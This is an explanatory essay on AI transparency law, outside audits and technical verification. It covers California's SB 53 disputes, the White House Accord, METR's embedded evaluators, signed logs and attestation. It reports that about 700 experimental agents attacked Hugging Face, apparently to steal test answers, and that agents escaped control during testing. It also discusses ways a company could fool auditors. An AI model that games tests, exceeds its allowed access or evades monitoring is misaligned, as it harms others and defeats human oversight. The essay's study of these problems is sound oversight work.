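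| Routing | No specific entry | Get a summary on the same condition |
| Steering | May learn of a reseller's changes to the model's output | Get a summary on the same condition |
| Live experiments | No specific entry | No specific entry |

OpenAI's router for suspected hackers could therefore appear in a California transparency report, but its router for emotional conversations probably would not. Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research would belong in a report only if Anthropic's framework called for them, and the company could try to redact the details.

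Under SB 53, making a model available mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. A company might argue that an A/B test of a new model on paying customers therefore isn't deployment, even though those customers are using the model for their own work. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a related case, in which users appear to have had access to a new Google model for seven days before Google announced it. Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model.

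### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI was sending some high-risk requests for that model to a weaker one. OpenAI's safety framework called for special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity capability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or concealing their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, Nolan reported.

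OpenAI replied that the model needed those safeguards only if it combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it released with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

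The published documents settled only parts of this dispute.

| Question | What outsiders could check | What they couldn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as High in cybersecurity? | OpenAI said so | Nothing important |
| Did the framework require extra safeguards? | Its wording | What its writers had intended |
| Could the model work alone for long periods? | The released model's performance on their own tests | The full basis for OpenAI's expert judgement |
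| Were the safeguards in place? | Whether the system card described them | Whether OpenAI had others that it didn't describe |

OpenAI's defence is weakest on autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was in rating the model High in cybersecurity, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation.

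A sincere misreading of the framework might not excuse OpenAI either. SB 53 protects a misleading statement made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. OpenAI could still win by showing its reading was correct. Publishing the clarification in the framework before the release would have avoided much of the argument.

The dispute has no known outcome. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could compare the documents and complain publicly, but it couldn't force OpenAI to produce the records needed to answer the remaining questions.

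### Missing ratings and vague promises

The Midas Project's next complaint was easier for outsiders to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, with separate risk tiers for cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and weapons such as biological ones. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had promised to give each new model a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers.

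OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. The cards contained assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 requires a summary of the results, so an unpublished rating wouldn't fully answer the complaint.

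A precise promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. Before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Model Republic. Anyone could see the mismatch, though xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. If xAI had promised only to "consider honesty", there would have been no limit to compare the score with.

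The California State Assembly described SB 53 as a very light-touch bill that relied on transparency. The state could keep that approach and still require a few common items, such as a result for every risk category the developer names and a reason for any it leaves out.

### An attack that didn't require a report

Mission Local reported that about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services said at a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

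That could happen because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, except in certain cases where a model deceives its developer. An attack on a company's servers can be serious and still cause neither injuries nor $1 billion in damage. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. It had opposed SB 53 as a bill, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it asked the state to strengthen the law that August.

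The confidential summaries of internal risk were designed for dangers like this one, which involved unreleased models. They could have warned officials about weak test environments before anyone was harmed. But the summaries include only what the company knows and chooses to report, and OpenAI reportedly learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in November and accused it of obstructing his investigation and failing to contain its agents (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

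The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the Attorney General's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. If the allegations are true, even a state with subpoena powers can have trouble getting the facts after an incident, which strengthens the case for requiring companies to report incidents when they happen.

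### New York's law and the federal effort to override the states

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had suggested that coordination between the two states could help their laws withstand a federal challenge.

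That challenge began the day the budget office issued M-26-04, when President Trump signed a separate order directing the Justice Department to fight some state AI laws in court. In *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*, GovWin expected states to contest the order. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override SB 53.

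By June 2026, members of both parties had drafted a federal bill, the Great American AI Act. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a competing OpenAI blueprint for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into a national framework. Neither a draft bill nor a blueprint displaces state law, and California was still suing under its own laws in November.

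SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer. A confidentiality clause in such a contract might therefore keep secret something that California would otherwise require the developer to publish.

Companies can also challenge transparency laws on constitutional grounds. xAI has sued over a different California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that a district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but warns that an appeal could weaken transparency laws across the country.

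### A buyer's contract and a public duty

A federal buyer has two advantages over California. It can ask for the facts that matter to a particular use, including the system prompt, which SB 53 doesn't cover. It can also make payment depend on the answer. If a vendor refuses to fix a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. By contrast, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

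But under M-26-04, agencies can require documents only from companies that sell to the government, and those companies can offer agencies a neutral version of a product while selling a different one to everyone else. An agency may also lack the time or expertise to use the documents it receives. If the documents are confidential, the Midas Project and other outsiders can't use them to catch mistakes the agency missed.

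California's law gives everyone the same public documents and covers developers that never seek a government contract. Outsiders found the missing risk tiers because OpenAI had to publish both its promises and its results. The law works less well when the important evidence is inside the company or when the company's promise is too vague to break.

California and the federal government could each adopt part of the other's approach. California could give its Attorney General quick access to redacted passages when a credible complaint depends on them. Federal agencies could publish the prompts and filter categories they obtain for chatbots that serve the public.

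## Outside auditors: the White House Accord and the problem of checking what companies say

A regulator or customer who wants to check a company's account of its own servers usually has to get the evidence from that company. Six AI companies have now promised to hire outsiders to do some of the checking. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The two-page accord has four layers of oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

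1. The company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

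The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

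The accord requires companies to hire auditors a month before it requires them to have standards to audit against. An auditor could help write the standards in the meantime, but would then be judging its own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives this as an example of a conflict of interest and complains that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence means.

| Question | What the companies have agreed | What is still open |
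|---|---|---|
| Who may audit? | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Qualifications, and which business ties rule a firm out |
| What will the auditor assess? | Whether the safety controls work | Which records, models and staff the auditor can see |
| Who receives the findings? | A committee of the board | Whether the government, customers or the public see any of them |
| When? | Hiring by 31 December 2026 | When the first audit must end, and how often to repeat it |

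The January standards may not answer these questions, since they concern the companies' controls and not the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from rules that keep out less qualified competitors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor's commentary for Federal News Network, argues openly that such rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut. But both auditors have a point, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a cheap and lenient one.

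The accord is also mainly about dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. An auditor could do everything it requires without asking whether ChatGPT tells users when it switches them to a different model, or what experiments OpenAI is running on them.

### Which facts need an auditor

Publishing some facts about a deployed system, such as the threshold of a filter against cyberattacks or the list of steering interventions in use, would help attackers or competitors. Yet outsiders have good reason not to take the company's word for these facts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publication can't solve this problem, because many of the details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent experts study the private information and publish conclusions that other people can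 rely on, as accountants do with a company's books.

Suppose Anthropic says it has stopped steering answers in secret. An auditor could draw n requests at random from the company's records and check whether a hidden intervention acted on any of them. If the true share of steered requests is s, the chance that the sample contains none is

(1 − s)^n

Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits of June 2026 would affect 0.03% of traffic. If the company were still steering requests at that rate, a random sample of 10,000 would include no steered requests about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000). An auditor who knew which users were most likely to be affected could use a much smaller sample. If Anthropic were steering 3% of the requests from AI developers, a sample of 100 of their requests would be about as reliable.

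To do this, the auditor has to read customers' private requests, but can publish the result in one sentence that reveals nothing about those customers or the steering method. The result is reliable only if the records are complete, however, and a company that wanted to deceive the auditor could remove the steered requests before handing them over.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage runs AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit can tell how much it rules out.

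| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice; proposed as the baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | See more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
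| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The sampling exercise would give little protection against fraud at AAL-1, because the auditor would have to accept the company's records as complete. At AAL-2, the auditor might interview the engineers who run the servers, or compare the records with the computing power the company used. The auditor could be confident that nobody had tampered with the files only at AAL-4.

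The access Brundage and colleagues have in mind includes a model's internal workings, its training, the company's use of computing power, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Audits with a broader scope or a higher level of assurance would need more access. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

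Auditors at every level would have to be independent. They would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a friendly firm. They would also have to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper recommends urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, along with an "auditor of auditors". The model for this overseer is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after several large accounting scandals.

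Unlike the accord, the proposal includes social harms, such as addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm, in its four categories of risk, so an audit on these lines would cover the ChatGPT update that flattered people. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the proposal, but they know from experience what companies tend to withhold.

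Audits can go out of date quickly. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit, like the EU's six-monthly reports, would miss most changes to a router that the company adjusts weekly. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. Automated monitoring would cover the parts that change often, and a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review.

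### From the chat window to the office

In 2024, Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors couldn't do their job properly with black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read the answers. An auditor can find failures this way, but only those that his questions happen to trigger, and he often can't tell what caused them. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison, for example, the model may have refused or a filter may have blocked its answer.

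The researchers recommended two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal activity, and lets an auditor search for weak points mathematically or retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Outside-the-box access is more useful for checking most facts about deployment, because an auditor can't learn from a model's weights that the company is running an A/B test, for example.

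Access has improved a lot since then, at least for METR, the non-profit that tested Mythos 5.2. In a 2025 pilot, METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It warned that this kind of review would not withstand a developer trying to game it. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a broader exercise. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning.

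Reviewers with this access have publicly disagreed with the company. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic went further in October by giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can redact confidential information but cannot veto the publication of the team's conclusions.

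The team's first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

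In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can use that conclusion without seeing the evidence, but can't easily judge whether it is right. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of experts might have reached a different view. Giving another organisation the same access would be a good way to find out, and Anthropic would not have to publish anything.

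METR's reviews concerned catastrophic risk, so they don't show whether Claude's answers to ordinary customers come from the model those customers chose. But people with an employee's access could probably check that too, if it were part of their job.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In a September essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting such "embedded" evaluators. In November he proposed including them in a law for frontier developers, along with mandatory risk assessments and tests by outsiders. His plan would also let the government block risky training.

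Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that public tests miss. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that companies often run their newest models internally with safeguards off, so the tests they publish may not represent how they use the models. "We can't trust them completely," he said in the article of that title (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off in the test from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and an evaluator inside the company could have asked about that before the test began.

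David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large companies can absorb the cost of resident evaluators much more easily than startups. Desai worries about audits in general for a similar reason and wants the requirements to match the risk. A law that applied only to the most capable models would answer much of this objection, but not the suspicion that Anthropic wants to write the rules for its competitors.

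Evaluators may also become too close to the company, because they share an office with its staff, depend on their cooperation and may hope to work there one day. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on this problem, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, editorial control over their reports and direct contact with the board. Companies could request redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an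 unflattering report.

One of their conditions is that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, seems to conflict with this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture may evaluate Claude honestly, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe.

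Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It would be better for all frontier developers to pay into a common fund and for an independent body to choose each company's evaluator. A developer then couldn't punish an evaluator for a critical report by hiring someone else.

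Even with good access, evaluators will need software to search a large AI company's records, because there are far more than six people can read. But Chan described the AI tools that investigators used on the records of the Hugging Face attack as "super, super unreliable".

### Hashes and signed logs

Cryptography can do some of the checking automatically. The simplest tool is a hash, the short fingerprint that EU regulators can request as evidence of a model's authenticity. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

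A company could commit itself to a system prompt without revealing it by publishing only the prompt's hash. If a dispute arises later, the company shows the prompt to an auditor, who calculates its hash and compares it with the published one. If the two match, the prompt is the one the company originally hashed.

Hashes of short or predictable texts can leak information. Suppose a customer knows every word of a furniture shop's prompt except the lowest price the bot may accept. She could insert each possible price, calculate the hash and stop when it matches the shop's hash. The shop can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, and showing that string only to the auditor.

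A single hash doesn't record a history of changes, so the company also needs a log. In a chained log, the company calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

hash(n) = H(hash(n−1), entry(n))

H is the hash function. The company then signs the result with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later deletes Tuesday's edit, the hashes from Tuesday onwards no longer match the log. The company could recalculate and sign the whole chain again, so it has to regularly send the latest hash to an outsider. An auditor who kept Wednesday's hash would notice that the new chain didn't include it.

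Outsiders can't use a signed log to find an edit that the company never entered. xAI's published prompts lacked the lines it later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, and signed versions of those files would have lacked them too. To detect such omissions, outsiders need evidence of what the servers are running.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Secure hardware can supply that evidence through attestation, a signed statement from a chip about the software on its machine. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, a service it announced in June 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple wanted to show that nobody, including its own staff, could read those requests. In simplified form, the process works like this:

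1. Apple records the hash of each version of the server software in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. It also releases the software for researchers to inspect.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software by calculating hashes.
3. A protected part of the chip signs those measurements with a key that never leaves it.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the public log.
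5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise it doesn't send the request.
6. The server answers the request and then deletes it.

Apple also designed the servers without the remote access that engineers normally use to fix problems, because an engineer with that access could read the requests. It gave researchers tools to run the server software on their own Macs and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious attacks.

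Users still have to trust Apple to some extent, because it makes both the phone that does the checking and the chip that signs the statement. A flaw in either could undermine the check. But a secret change to the server software would be much harder to hide than at an ordinary company, since phones wouldn't use a server whose software wasn't in the log.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it behaves well. If OpenAI had used attestation in April 2025, users' phones could have confirmed that the servers were running the approved version of GPT-4o, and that version would still have flattered them. The hash of a filter also can't show how many harmless questions the filter blocks. People still have to test the system to find these things out.

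Audits and attestation would therefore work well together. An auditor could inspect a confidential system prompt, a filter and a set of steering vectors, then sign their hashes. The chat app would check that the server was running the signed versions, so users could confirm each day that these were still in place without seeing their contents.

Frequent changes would make this difficult, because every edit produces a new hash. The auditor could let small prompt changes go live at once and review a sample later, but require inspection before the company changes who gets rerouted or adds a steering intervention. The hardware would also have to cover the router, because otherwise the company could send some requests to an unchecked model on another server. Cai and colleagues found that running a small model in secure hardware slowed it only slightly, but a company with several large models and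 weekly experiments would have much more engineering to do.

### Researchers who test without an invitation

Much of what the public knows about deployed AI systems comes from people no company hired. A developer identified the model underneath Composer 2 by intercepting the tool's requests, and ChatGPT users discovered the safety router's wider reach. An official auditor might have found these things too, but might not have been allowed to publish them.

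People who test an AI system without the company's invitation can lose their accounts, because terms of use often prohibit attempts to get around safeguards. Some researchers also fear lawsuits under American anti-hacking law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes that companies promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research.

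Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments and developers adopt "targeted" safe harbours for both researchers and auditors, provided that auditors follow established good practice. Without this condition, a criminal could claim that an attack was research, and a careless researcher could avoid paying for damage. Reasonable rules would include not accessing other people's data and giving the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before publishing it.

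The account promise is harder to keep than the legal one, because a researcher testing a filter looks much like an attacker. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted outside organisations, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance. That makes sense for someone trying to get working attack code out of a model, but it would be excessive for someone who asks a chatbot to choose a colour 50 times to find out which model is answering. Companies could protect that kind of test no matter who runs it.
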